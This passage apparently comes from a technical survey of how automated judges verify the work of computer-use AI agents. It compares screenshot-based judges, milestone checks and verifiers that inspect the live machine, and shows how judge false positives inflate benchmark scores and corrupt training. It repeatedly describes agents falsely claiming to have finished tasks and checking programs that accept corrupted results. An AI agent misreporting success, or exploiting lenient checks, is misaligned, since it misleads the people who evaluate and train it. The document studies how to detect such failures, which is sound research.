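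Rosset and colleagues gave the finished verifier to an AI research agent, which improved the verifier's agreement with people a little further. The most useful change was to show the final step the rubric score and require it to name a specific serious problem before failing a run that had earned at least 95% of its points.

There is less evidence from phone tasks that elaborate judge designs help. Wang and colleagues compared five judging methods from earlier papers with a simple one of their own, which reads the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots in one call. The simple judge was the most accurate on three of the five backbone models and within 1.2 percentage points of the best on the other two.

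When two weak methods were excluded, the choice of backbone explained 49% of the variance in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%. With those two included, the method explained 49% and the backbone 21%. The comparison did not include the Universal Verifier, and phone runs may be short enough that evenly spaced screenshots usually include the important ones. Choosing the right screenshots probably matters more when the run is long and the instruction has many conditions.

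### More screenshots or sharper ones?

Wang and colleagues could also change one input at a time with the simple phone judge. They compared a few sharp screenshots with many blurry ones at roughly equal cost. The first row comes from a separate test of other inputs, but three full-size screenshots should cost about the same.

| Screenshots | Resolution | Accuracy with GPT-5-mini | Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
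|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | full | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Accuracy was highest with 16 moderately sharp screenshots. With only three, the judge presumably missed important moments. With 192, it had screenshots of nearly every moment but probably couldn't read many of them. On a large desktop screen with small text, fewer but sharper screenshots may work better.

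Adding a text list of the interface elements made almost no difference on phones. With three screenshots, it raised Qwen's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.4. Adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and did not change Qwen's.

Sun and colleagues found something similar on WebArena, where the recordings include accessibility trees. They gave three existing judges either the trees alone or the trees with screenshots, and no judge's accuracy changed by more than two points. Running one of these judges ten times on each OSReward recording also helped little, raising its accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5%.

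### Checking a run by milestones

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four models to check a task's required intermediate steps. The first picks milestones, such as reaching the camera preview and then taking the photo, and describes what should have changed on screen at each one. The second compares the screenshots just before and after each milestone. The third reviews the list for gaps, such as a missing check that the final state persisted, and can send it back for revision. The fourth reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

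The test covered 1,409 runs from five benchmarks, about half of them successes under the benchmarks' own rules. The comparison judge read only the last two screenshots. With both judges running on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.0%. Based on the published precision and recall, false positives fell from about 12% to 6% and false negatives from about 29% to 18%.

The reviewer contributed little to this gain. Without it, accuracy was still 86.9%, with about 15% false positives and 12% false negatives. Adding it mostly made the judge stricter, which Li and colleagues wanted because they planned to use the verdicts for training. In another test, they removed the final model and accepted a run only if every milestone passed. That judge rejected 95% of successful runs, presumably because agents often recover from a failed step or because some milestones were unnecessary.

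Sun and colleagues later ran a reduced version of OS-Themis on OSReward with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing the four-model exchange with two model calls and using fewer milestones and screenshots. Its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model that read the last five screenshots. Restoring the original number of milestones and screenshots raised average balanced accuracy only from 74.2% to 75.9%. This is weak evidence against the full system, since the exchange between the models may be what makes it work, but it suggests that milestones alone are not enough.

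### Letting the judge search the recording

In the AgentHorizon tests, Lù and colleagues also ran models as agents that could open files, read the action log and choose which screenshots to look at. The table compares these judges, on the hard part of the collection, with the ones that received the whole run in a single request. The last column gives the average number of screenshots the judge opened per run across the whole collection, where the median run has 121 steps.

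| Judge | Balanced accuracy, single request | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Screenshots opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |
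| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 1.2 |

GPT-5.5 improved on both counts, accepting 72% of the valid runs instead of 56% and 10% of the swapped ones instead of 19%. Qwen 3.6 27B accepted slightly fewer swapped runs with tools, but it also accepted fewer valid runs, 75% instead of 94%.

A judge that can search must also decide when it has seen enough. The instructions asked each judge to look at at least one screenshot, and Gemma 4 31B opened about one on average. Several weaker models may have stopped too early, although Gemma 4 26B-A4B did slightly better with tools while opening hardly any screenshots.

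We can't credit GPT-5.5's whole gain to searching, because the single-request judges saw heavily shrunken screenshots, while a judge with tools opened the image files itself and may have seen more detail. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the score. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% and 70.4% with two such programs and 51.2% with a third.

### Where the gains stop

The hard subset of OSReward is a good place to look for an upper limit on judge accuracy. Sun and colleagues tried six strong backbones in the single-call judge described earlier, and accuracy was between 57.0% and 69.7% on these runs, compared with 87% to 90% on the full set.

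Their own verifier, VeriCUA, searches a recording much more thoroughly. It looks through the run before writing its rubric, then performs up to three separate audits. In each audit, it looks first for evidence that the agent met a requirement and then for evidence that the agent did not, opening individual frames and enlarging parts of them. With Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA reached 70.4% accuracy on the hard runs, compared with 57.0% for a single call to the same model.

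Balanced accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%, so much of that 13-point gain came from a change in strictness. On the full set, accuracy was almost the same (87.2% and 87.0%), and VeriCUA's balanced accuracy was about two points lower than the single call's. The search helped more with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising balanced accuracy on the hard runs from 61.6% to 69.2%. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

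No combination of method and model in these tests exceeded 70% balanced accuracy on the hard runs. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on OSWorld-Pro suggest. But some of the remaining errors probably come from ambiguous instructions, doubtful labels and recordings that do not contain the answer, and reading the screenshots better cannot fix those.

### When the judge should decline to rule

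VeriCUA has explicit rules for deciding whether a recording is enough to judge a run. It counts a requirement as met only if every completed audit found an observation that supports it, such as a screenshot from after the relevant action. The agent's statement that it finished does not count as support. A requirement is unmet only if separate checks contradict it, and otherwise it remains unknown. The run is a success if all mandatory requirements are met, a failure if any is unmet, and undecided if some are unknown and none is unmet.

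From screenshots alone, these rules settled only 33% of the WebArena runs. For the rest, Sun and colleagues' verifier falls back on a quick judgment it made before the audits, so every run gets a verdict. Adding accessibility trees let the rules settle 75% of the runs, which gave many more verdicts explicit support, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%. With trees and no screenshots, the rules settled 85% of the runs, but accuracy fell to 76.7%, perhaps because the text leaves out some visible evidence.

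An unsettled run does not have to receive a forced verdict. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the run succeeded. Let a false positive do harm F, a false negative harm N, and an abstention harm A, for example the cost of asking a person or discarding the run. The expected harm of each choice is then:

- accept: (1 − p) × F
- reject: p × N
- abstain: A

Abstaining is best when A is smaller than the expected harm of accepting and the expected harm of rejecting. Of the 40 look-alike spreadsheet runs discussed earlier, 30 had succeeded, so p = 0.75. If a false positive does three times as much harm as a false negative, with F = 3 and N = 1, accepting and rejecting both have an expected harm of 0.75. With A = 0.3, abstaining is the best choice for these runs and for any others with p between 0.3 and 0.9. This range shrinks as A rises and disappears when A reaches 0.75.

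This calculation needs a realistic value of p, and the judge does not get one from a confident tone or a tidy final screen. Requiring explicit evidence is one way to find the runs where p is uncertain. On OSReward, the quick first judgment rejected 625 runs, and 83.8% of those rejections were correct. VeriCUA's audits also found enough evidence to reject 179 of these runs, and 92.7% of those rejections were correct.

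The audits increased reliability but greatly reduced coverage. They did not confirm the other 446 rejections, about 80% of which were also correct. A developer who needs only a small set of dependable verdicts might accept this, but someone measuring an agent's success rate cannot simply drop the unsettled runs, because they may succeed more or less often than the rest.

The Universal Verifier fails a run if the agent did not look at everything it needed, which may partly explain why it rejects about a third of the successful runs. A judge that abstains can at least separate runs where the agent failed from runs whose outcome can't be determined from the recording. VeriCUA also records which requirements are still unknown, so a person or program with access to the machine can check just those.

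## What does a judge learn by inspecting the machine itself?

When a recording doesn't show whether the agent met a requirement, a judge can often find out by opening a file, querying a database or reopening a menu on the machine the agent used. Researchers can automate these checks by preparing inspection programs for an application in advance, having a model write a program for each task, or sending a second agent to explore the machine after the run. All of these methods need access to the machine, or a saved copy of it, after the agent stops.

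### Checks prepared for each application

OSWorld's evaluation functions mostly serve individual tasks. For *OpenComputer*, Wei and colleagues instead had an AI agent write one inspection program per application, shared by all tasks in that application. The program runs inside the virtual desktop and answers a fixed set of queries, such as whether a tag exists or which formula a cell contains. The 33 applications have about 18 queries each.

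The agent first lists the parts of the application's state that a program can read, then picks the most reliable channel for each. A program can parse saved documents directly or query the SQLite databases where many applications keep histories, bookmarks or libraries. Browsers have a debugging interface that reports open tabs and page contents, and LibreOffice has an interface called UNO that lets another program read an open document. On Linux, many desktop programs also report their status over a messaging system called D-Bus.

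These channels can give different results for an unsaved edit. A UNO query reads the workbook open in memory, so it finds the edit even if the agent hasn't saved it, while a program that parses the file on disk finds only what the agent saved. A check on the machine therefore removes the screenshot's ambiguity only if the check's author chose the channel that matches the question.

Each inspection program has to pass tests against the real application, including cases where the right answer is "no" and cases where a file is missing or the application is closed. Wei and colleagues then run the repair loop whose results appeared earlier. A strong agent carries out about 15 fairly easy tasks in the application, and the system stores each recording and final state. When the program and a model disagree about a requirement, a comparison step decides which was wrong. If it was the program, the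 system may rewrite the program's code or documentation, but not the recording, the task or the expected result. It then reruns the program on the same stored state.

The loop fixed 68 errors, 47 of them in one round, 15 in two and 6 in three. The repaired darktable check reads two databases, one for the tag names and one for the links between tags and pictures. The system keeps a note about the mistake for later tasks.

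The loop uses a model's verdict as its target, which is risky because models often accept runs they should reject. If the comparison step treated a check's correct rejection as an error, the "repair" would make the check more lenient. The checks agreed with human annotators much more often after the repairs, so this probably did not happen often.

### Checks that a model writes for one task

A model can also write a checking program directly from the instruction, so any task in any application could have a state check. Sun and colleagues tested programs written this way and found that they accepted almost as many failures as a judge that saw only the last screenshot. The model that wrote them had not explored the application first, and it had neither the recording nor a copy of the state before the run. In the scientific software, the programs rarely rejected an agent's false report of success.

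Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Who Grades the Graders?*, a paper from Scale AI, which builds training data and evaluations. They had coding models write 603 checking programs for computer-use tasks, and every program gave the reference answer a full score. They then took 38 tasks from professional office work, changed the most important number in each finished document, and ran the checks again. All 38 programs still passed the corrupted documents. In 25 cases the score did not change. The other 13 programs detected the wrong number, but it was only one item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by 0.4% to 10.7%.

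The usual test of a checking program is whether it accepts the correct answer. This can reveal false negatives but not false positives, because a program that accepted everything would pass. Mark Shi and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately corrupting important values and confirming that the score drops. They also recommend strict pass-or-fail conditions for essential facts, so that a good score on minor items cannot compensate for a wrong headline figure. *OpenComputer* avoids this problem in its success rate, which requires every check to pass, though it also reports an average score that gives partial credit.

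### Sending a second agent to look

A second agent can inspect an application through its ordinary interface, and it needs no information about where the application stores its data. In PRORE, Dai and colleagues divide the work between a general model, the reasoner, and a smaller agent trained to operate phones. The reasoner reads the instruction, infers what should be true if the task is done, and writes a short probing task. If the original task was to create a contact, the probing task might be "What is the phone number for the contact Hugo Pereira?" The phone agent goes to the right page and collects what it finds. It then summarises the original run and its own findings as two sets of short claims, which the reasoner compares to decide whether the task succeeded.

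Finding information is usually easier than changing it. On AndroidWorld, the phone agent completed 67% of the probing tasks in about 6 steps each, and 54% of the original types of task in about 15 steps each. But it failed a third of the probes, and when a search fails, the reasoner can easily conclude that the evidence doesn't exist.

The probing task can also test less than the original task requires. In one published example, the task is to delete duplicate expenses while keeping one copy of each. The probe checks only whether the list contains duplicates, so an agent that deleted every expense would pass. For "Take one photo", the probe is to find the most recent photo in the gallery, which may not reveal that the agent took three.

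Across runs from three phone agents on AndroidWorld, PRORE judged 93.7% correctly, while the best judge that relied on recordings reached 88.4%. One of the agents succeeded in only 8% of its runs, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 92% on those. A test of PRORE's components is more informative. Without probing, the judge accepted about 16% of failed runs and rejected about 6% of successful ones. With a simple probing prompt, it accepted fewer than 6% of failures but rejected about 15% of successes, presumably because the phone agent often failed to find evidence that was there. Adding better probing tasks and the comparison of claims brought wrong rejections back down to about 6%, with about 7% of failures accepted. This test used only about 115 runs, so one percentage point in either error rate is roughly half a run.

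Cui and colleagues argue that PRORE probes too much and makes too little use of the recording. Their system, VAGEN, gives one agent both the recording and the live machine, and tells it to work in three stages:

1. The agent reads the final screenshot and a summary of the actions, and gives a verdict if the evidence is clear.
2. If not, it opens earlier screenshots that seem relevant, and stops as soon as it has enough evidence.
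3. If the recording doesn't settle the question, it inspects the machine, using shell commands, short Python programs or the mouse and keyboard.

The summary keeps what the original agent observed and did but leaves out its plans and self-assessment, which often contain mistakes. In the Do Not Disturb run described earlier, the verifier opened two screenshots from the recording before moving to the third stage. After finding the switch off, it ran several shell commands to confirm the setting.

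Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on 361 desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the judges used the same model. The initial labels came from the official scripts. Two researchers then re-examined every run the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 were successes. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Evidence | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
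|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 73.8% | 23% | 27% |
| AndroidGen | Last screenshot and all actions | 80.2% | 12% | 23% |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 24% | 11% |
| PRORE | Probes of the live machine | 87.3% | 19% | 9% |
| VAGEN | Recording, then the live machine | 92.9% | 12% | 5% |

VAGEN accepted about as many failures as the strict AndroidGen judge, but rejected far fewer successes. It accepted half as many failures as the more lenient FullTrajEval. Live access therefore made the judge better at telling good runs from bad, rather than only changing how strict it was. When Cui and colleagues removed the tools for inspecting the machine, VAGEN's accuracy against the official scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as FullTrajEval's 78.1%.

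### Which evidence can settle a requirement?

VAGEN's agent decides when it has seen enough. VeriCUA uses fixed rules instead, and its rules for a live machine differ from the rules for recordings described in the previous section.

VeriCUA first explores the machine to find its applications, folders and databases. It then turns the instruction into requirements and writes checks for each one, using two that read different sources where possible. Each check is a list of permitted read operations and a condition on their results. The software that runs these operations labels every result. *Attested* evidence is an observation of the machine, while *asserted* evidence only records what the agent intended or claimed. Observations are also either *persistent*, such as the contents of a file, or *volatile*, such as the current screen.

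If a user asks an agent to save a note with the text "ready for pickup" in a phone app, the requirements are that a new note exists and contains this text. VeriCUA may find a folder where the app keeps its notes, but that folder is only a place to look for the note, since the user didn't ask for a particular location.

| Evidence | What it supports | Is the note saved? |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows that the agent typed the text and tapped Save | The agent tried to save the note | Unknown |
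| The agent reports that it saved the note | The agent claims success | Unknown |
| A new screenshot shows the text in the editor | The text is visible now | Unknown |
| A file read returns the text | The text is in storage | Yes |
| A file search finds no note | The note is not where the search looked | Unknown |
| Two separate checks contradict the requirement | The text is probably not in storage | No |

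A single file read that returns the right text is enough to confirm the requirement. If the read returns an older version of the note, VeriCUA fails the run only if a separate check also contradicts the requirement. Otherwise, it abstains.

Finding a note's text in the app's storage is stronger evidence than failing to find it. A search may miss a saved note because the app stores its notes in a database or under a file name that the search did not cover. If the exact text is in storage, someone most likely saved it. An old note with the same text could still mislead the check, so on AndroidWorld the system also records the app's storage before the run to establish what changed.

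### What live access adds

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on the same three environments as the plain last-screenshot judge. VeriCUA's false-positive rate was half the judge's on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, and less than a quarter of it on ScienceBoard. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished.

| Environment | False-positive rate | Successful runs accepted | Runs that received a verdict | False-positive rate without abstentions |
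|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% | about 9% |
| OSWorld | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% | about 17% |
| ScienceBoard | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% | about 8% |

The second column counts every abstention as a rejection, which makes false positives look rarer. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the failures on which VeriCUA gave no verdict, so its rates are higher, but they are still well below those of the plain judge. On OSWorld, setting aside the 18 or so mistakes by the official evaluator mentioned earlier, VeriCUA accepted about 10 of 183 failures, or 5%. However, it gave no verdict on about 42 of the 160 successful runs, so it accepted slightly fewer successes than the plain judge.

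In another experiment, on AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues first let VeriCUA inspect only the phone's interface, then added code that reads files, databases and settings. The share of successful runs it accepted rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, and the published figures imply that it correctly rejected 29 failures instead of 10. Every additional correct verdict rested on a file or an application's stored data. Access to this data let VeriCUA decide many runs it would otherwise have left undecided, but it still accepted 3 of the 41 failures, as it had with the interface alone.

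Code access seems to matter less for VAGEN. Removing its shell and Python tools lowered its accuracy on desktop runs by only about one point, while removing the mouse and keyboard lowered it by nearly four. On AndroidWorld, where it had no command line at all, VAGEN still judged 93.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs correctly. This is probably because VAGEN can navigate to the right page, where it can often check the result without querying the database. VeriCUA's interface tools can capture the current screen or list its elements but can't tap or scroll, so without code it can see little beyond the page where the agent stopped.

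These systems differ from ordinary judges in many ways besides access. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of access better in *AJ-Bench* by running the same model with and without it. They replayed 104 recorded OSWorld runs in office software to restore each machine's final state, then let the judge inspect the machine. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 100.

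| Type of document | GPT-5-mini, no access | GPT-5-mini, with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, no access | DeepSeek-V3.2, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |

If half of the runs succeeded, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 67, so the judges without access to the machine did poorly. Access helped in every row, but a cheap model with access did not beat every stronger model without it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.1 on presentations and 72.1 on text documents without access, about the same as GPT-5-mini with access. More reasoning did not reliably help. On spreadsheets and presentations, GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower with high reasoning effort than with medium. Allowing more interactions raised DeepSeek's scores, particularly on presentations and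 text documents.

A judge also needs to compare the machine with the log of what the agent did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal-assistant agents that call tools instead of operating a screen. In its verifier, SAURON, one model investigates and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check then fetches that source and confirms the claim before it can support a verdict. If the model claims that the agent e-mailed a report but the cited source does not exist, SAURON discards the claim.

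Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs and compared each faulty run with a clean one from the same episode, much as Mohammadi did. One type of fault was a *silent write failure*, in which the agent's action leaves the stored data unchanged. SAURON flagged the faulty runs in this group and none of the clean ones, a difference of 1.00 between the two rates. Another judge, Gandalf, could also inspect the data and had the entire log, but it scored −0.10, meaning it flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. A third judge, Archipelago, compares copies of the data from before and after the run. It also scored 1.00 on silent write failures, but only 0.08 across all 13 types of fault, many of which are visible only in the log.

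The experiment used 49 pairs per type and agents without a graphical interface, so the exact scores may not carry over to computer-use agents. But the failure closely resembles a Save click that misses its target, and Gandalf's result suggests that a judge can have both the log and the stored data and still fail to compare them. When SAURON had the evidence, most of its remaining disagreements with people were about how to interpret a requirement. This was the cause in 62 of 65 cases on another set of runs, and in most of them SAURON's interpretation was stricter.

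### What inspection can't reach

Sun and colleagues' software had administrator rights on the emulated test phones, so VeriCUA could read every store that the official evaluator reads. An ordinary phone or an airline's booking server would not allow this. Cui and colleagues left the Google Drive tasks out of their desktop test.

A judge that operates the interface can partly verify an outcome by looking at what the service displays. To verify the purchase of a book, VAGEN would open the shop's order page and look for the title. Finding it there is much better evidence than a recording that ends on a confirmation button. But the check requires the user's login, and it shows only what the shop displays at that moment, so an order that the shop cancels an hour later would still pass.

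Inspecting an application can also change it. Opening an e-mail usually marks it as read, and a stray tap may save a draft that the agent being judged had left unsaved, which would make a failed run look successful. PRORE instructs the reasoner to discard any claim about the probing agent's own actions, such as an accidental save, but this only works if the probing agent notices its mistake. VAGEN has a read-only mode, but it relies on instructions in the prompt and a second model that reviews the actions. VeriCUA is stricter. It permits only a fixed list of read operations and compares the stored data it inspects before and after the reads, but this restriction prevents it from opening another page.

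Repeated checks raise the same problem because each one should start from the state the agent left the machine in. VeriCUA takes about 15 seconds to restore a saved copy of the phone emulator. Cui and colleagues consider restoring full desktops slow and demanding on storage, and warn that replaying the agent's actions may not reproduce the same result. To avoid this, Wentao Shi and colleagues kept only tasks that ended in the same state each time they replayed them, so their results provide little evidence about software that behaves unpredictably.

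The checks take time and money too. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a program that a model writes without exploring the phone first. Exploring the phone and reading its data together took less than 10 seconds, while writing the checks took about half the total time. Developers can save some of that time by reusing the checks when agents repeat a task. PRORE costs about 6 cents per task, compared with 1 to 2 cents for judges that only read recordings. VAGEN needed 17 steps on average to verify a desktop run that had taken the agent 28. Ordinary state checks like those in *OpenComputer* need no model once somebody has written and tested them.

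Some outcomes are easier to judge from the screen than from stored data. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks from their benchmark because a program could not fully check the result. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. Excluding such tasks kept the scores reproducible but limited the benchmark to work that programs can check.

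A judge that reads files has the same weakness if its software drops the visual parts. Mark Shi and colleagues gave a model judge a perfect financial memo, and it awarded only half the points because the program that prepared the file had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. The judge still passed the requirements about the charts, though it noted that it could not verify them. When the researchers added a model that looked at the charts, the score for the perfect memo rose to 0.98, and the judge caught an error in another memo, where one bar showed a loss as a gain.

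VeriCUA also did better when it combined both kinds of evidence. On a set of difficult AndroidWorld runs, three passes that relied on code and structured data agreed with the official label 80.9% of the time. Adding a fourth pass that could look at screenshots and image files raised this to 87.0%. A smaller combination that included the visual pass also did better than the three passes without it.

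## What do false positives do to benchmark scores and to training?

A false positive raises the agent's benchmark score, and in training it also makes the agent more likely to repeat the failure.

### From error rates to a measured score

Suppose an agent really succeeds on a share p of its tasks. The judge accepts most of those successes, all but the false-negative rate (FNR), and it also accepts a share of the failures equal to its false-positive rate (FPR). The measured success rate m is the sum of the two:

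m = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o had a false-negative rate of 24% and a false-positive rate of 45% on the in-house web runs of Rosset and colleagues. The table shows the success rates this judge would report for agents of different strength.

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of accepted runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 0% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 30% |
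| 40% | 57.4% | 53% |
| 60% | 63.6% | 72% |
| 80% | 69.8% | 87% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

An agent that fails every task scores 45%, and a perfect one scores 76%. Agents with true success rates of 40% and 60% score about 6 points apart. If a developer trains a model to imitate accepted runs from an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, nearly half of the training examples are failures (last column).

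The formula can also be written as m = FPR + J × p, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR. J, known as Youden's index, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one and is 0.31 here. The measured difference between two agents is J times the true difference, so evaluators need far more tasks to detect it. If the true gap is 20 points, they need about 50 tasks per agent with a perfect judge, and about 500 with this one, for the measured gap to be twice its standard error.

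Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates weak agents and understates strong ones. The switch happens at a true success rate of FPR/(FPR + FNR), which is about 65% for a judge with these error rates. A strict judge understates almost every agent. The Universal Verifier, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 32% on the same runs, would report 28% for the agent with a true success rate of 40% and 41% for the agent at 60%. Both scores are too low, but the gap between them is 13 points instead of 6.

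### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

p = (m − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

A measured 57.4% then gives (0.574 − 0.45)/0.31, or 40% again. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. The correction requires J to be above zero, meaning that the judge accepts successes more often than failures.

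The error rates are estimated from only about 80 successes and 60 failures in the in-house set, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in them. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected score of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 67%, even if the agent attempts an unlimited number of tasks. About four fifths of that uncertainty comes from the labelled failures, so an evaluator who can label more runs should mostly label failed ones.

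The correction also inherits the blind spots of the labels, so it cannot account for hidden failures that the annotators missed.

### Do the error rates hold for every agent?

Correcting several agents' scores with one pair of error rates assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them. Rosset and colleagues provide a way to test this. On three web benchmarks, they compared the verdicts of each benchmark's own judge with those of the Universal Verifier. The runs came from two agents, the small Fara-7B and a stronger one based on GPT-5, with 276 to 599 runs per row.

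| Benchmark | Agent | Score from the benchmark's judge | Score from the Universal Verifier | False-positive rate of the benchmark's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
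| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% |

On each of the three benchmarks, the judge accepted a larger share of the stronger agent's failures than of the weaker agent's. This fits the earlier finding by Andrade and colleagues that judges are more lenient with strong agents.

If a judge's error rates differ between two agents, the gap between their scores can widen as well as shrink. On WebTailBench, the benchmark's judge put GPT-5 ahead of Fara-7B by 23 points, while the Universal Verifier put it ahead by 17. If the benchmark's judge had made mistakes on GPT-5's runs at the same rates as on Fara-7B's, its gap would have been about 10 points.

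However, the 37.9% comes from the Universal Verifier, which is also a judge and rejects nearly a third of successful runs. Fara-7B's true success rate on WebVoyager is therefore probably higher. Correcting for the verifier's errors gives about 50%, still far below the 74.6% that the benchmark reports.

Like the mislabelled runs described earlier, these wrong rejections inflate the false-positive rates in the table, especially for the stronger agent, which has more good runs to misjudge. After a rough correction, the rates fall from 25% and 49% to about 15% and 34% on WebTailBench, and from 23% and 49% to about 20% and 31% on Online-Mind2Web. The stronger agent still benefits more from false positives on both benchmarks.

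The correction fails on WebVoyager, where the Universal Verifier accepted 71% of GPT-5's runs. If it had rejected 32% of good runs, as it did with Fara-7B, it could have accepted at most 68%, even if GPT-5 had never failed. Its error rates on Fara-7B's runs evidently do not apply to GPT-5's.

The WebVoyager judge's published error rates transfer just as badly. Correcting Fara-7B's score of 74.6% gives 95% with the judge's error rates from the in-house runs and 52% with those from the Browserbase runs. For GPT-5, both sets of rates give a success rate above 100%.

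*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied how much false positives distort comparisons between two models. Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time, but the judge accepts 45% of the first agent's failures and 55% of the second's. Their raw scores are 57.4% and 63.4%, which gives the second agent a false lead of 6 points. Correcting both scores with the first agent's 45% rate gives 40% and 59%, which increases the false lead to 19 points.

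Fiedler found a real case in a test of two language models on exam questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's biology answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the same correction to both models' scores gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

A safer method is to label a sample of each agent's runs. The evaluator takes the agent's success rate in that sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all the agent's runs and its acceptance rate on the sample. The judge's errors affect both acceptance rates, so on average they cancel. In Fiedler's simulations, an estimator of this type stayed reliable when the shared correction failed. This method needs more labels, because each new agent must have its own.

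### Which judges rank agents correctly?

Many readers of a benchmark care less about exact scores than about which agent is better. Given enough tasks, any judge with a positive J would rank the agents correctly if its error rates were the same for all of them, but in practice the judge's ranking differs from the true one.

In the web runs that Lù and colleagues collected for *AgentRewardBench*, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge scored them 50.0% and 52.6%, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The percentages imply 78 runs per agent, so the judge credited Qwen2.5-VL with 15 extra successes and GPT-4o with 6. WebArena's official rules also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, but because they rejected many of GPT-4o's successful runs.

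Wang and colleagues compared rankings on a larger scale, using their phone runs. They paired four agents with six benchmarks and ranked the 24 pairings by the success rates that people had assigned, then again by the rates from each of their 30 judges. The choice of judge could move a pairing by up to 13 places. Some of these shifts reflect very small differences, since seven of the pairings had true success rates between 49% and 54%. The most accurate judge's ranking was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the same order).

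Wang and colleagues also asked which measure of a judge's quality best predicts how well it ranks agents. Across the 30 judges, the correlation with ranking quality was 0.90 for F1, 0.89 for accuracy and 0.87 for balanced accuracy, but 0.00 for precision. A judge can reach high precision by rejecting every doubtful run, but then it also rejects many successes, possibly more often for some agents than for others.

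One judge in the study accepted about 40% of failures and had a precision of 73%. Another accepted only about 7% and had a precision of 91%, but it rejected a third of the successes. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same, at 79.0% and 79.8%, but the lenient judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, and the strict judge's only 0.69. Since the balanced accuracies were so close, the strict judge's errors were probably spread less evenly across the pairings. That judge reads the actions and interface elements as text, so its errors may depend on how much of an app's state the text contains.

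### Why don't extra votes fix the problem?

Majority voting over one judge's repeated answers made almost no difference in the tests by Andrade and colleagues described earlier. Voting removes random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time it evaluates the same run.

Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager judge three times on the in-house set, and its false-positive rate was 45% with a standard deviation of one point. If the judge had accepted each of the roughly 60 failed runs independently at random with 45% probability, the standard deviation would have been about six points. The judge must therefore have accepted mostly the same failures each time.

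Tests on written answers have measured this more directly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ into the number of independent votes that n votes are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes are worth about 1.05.

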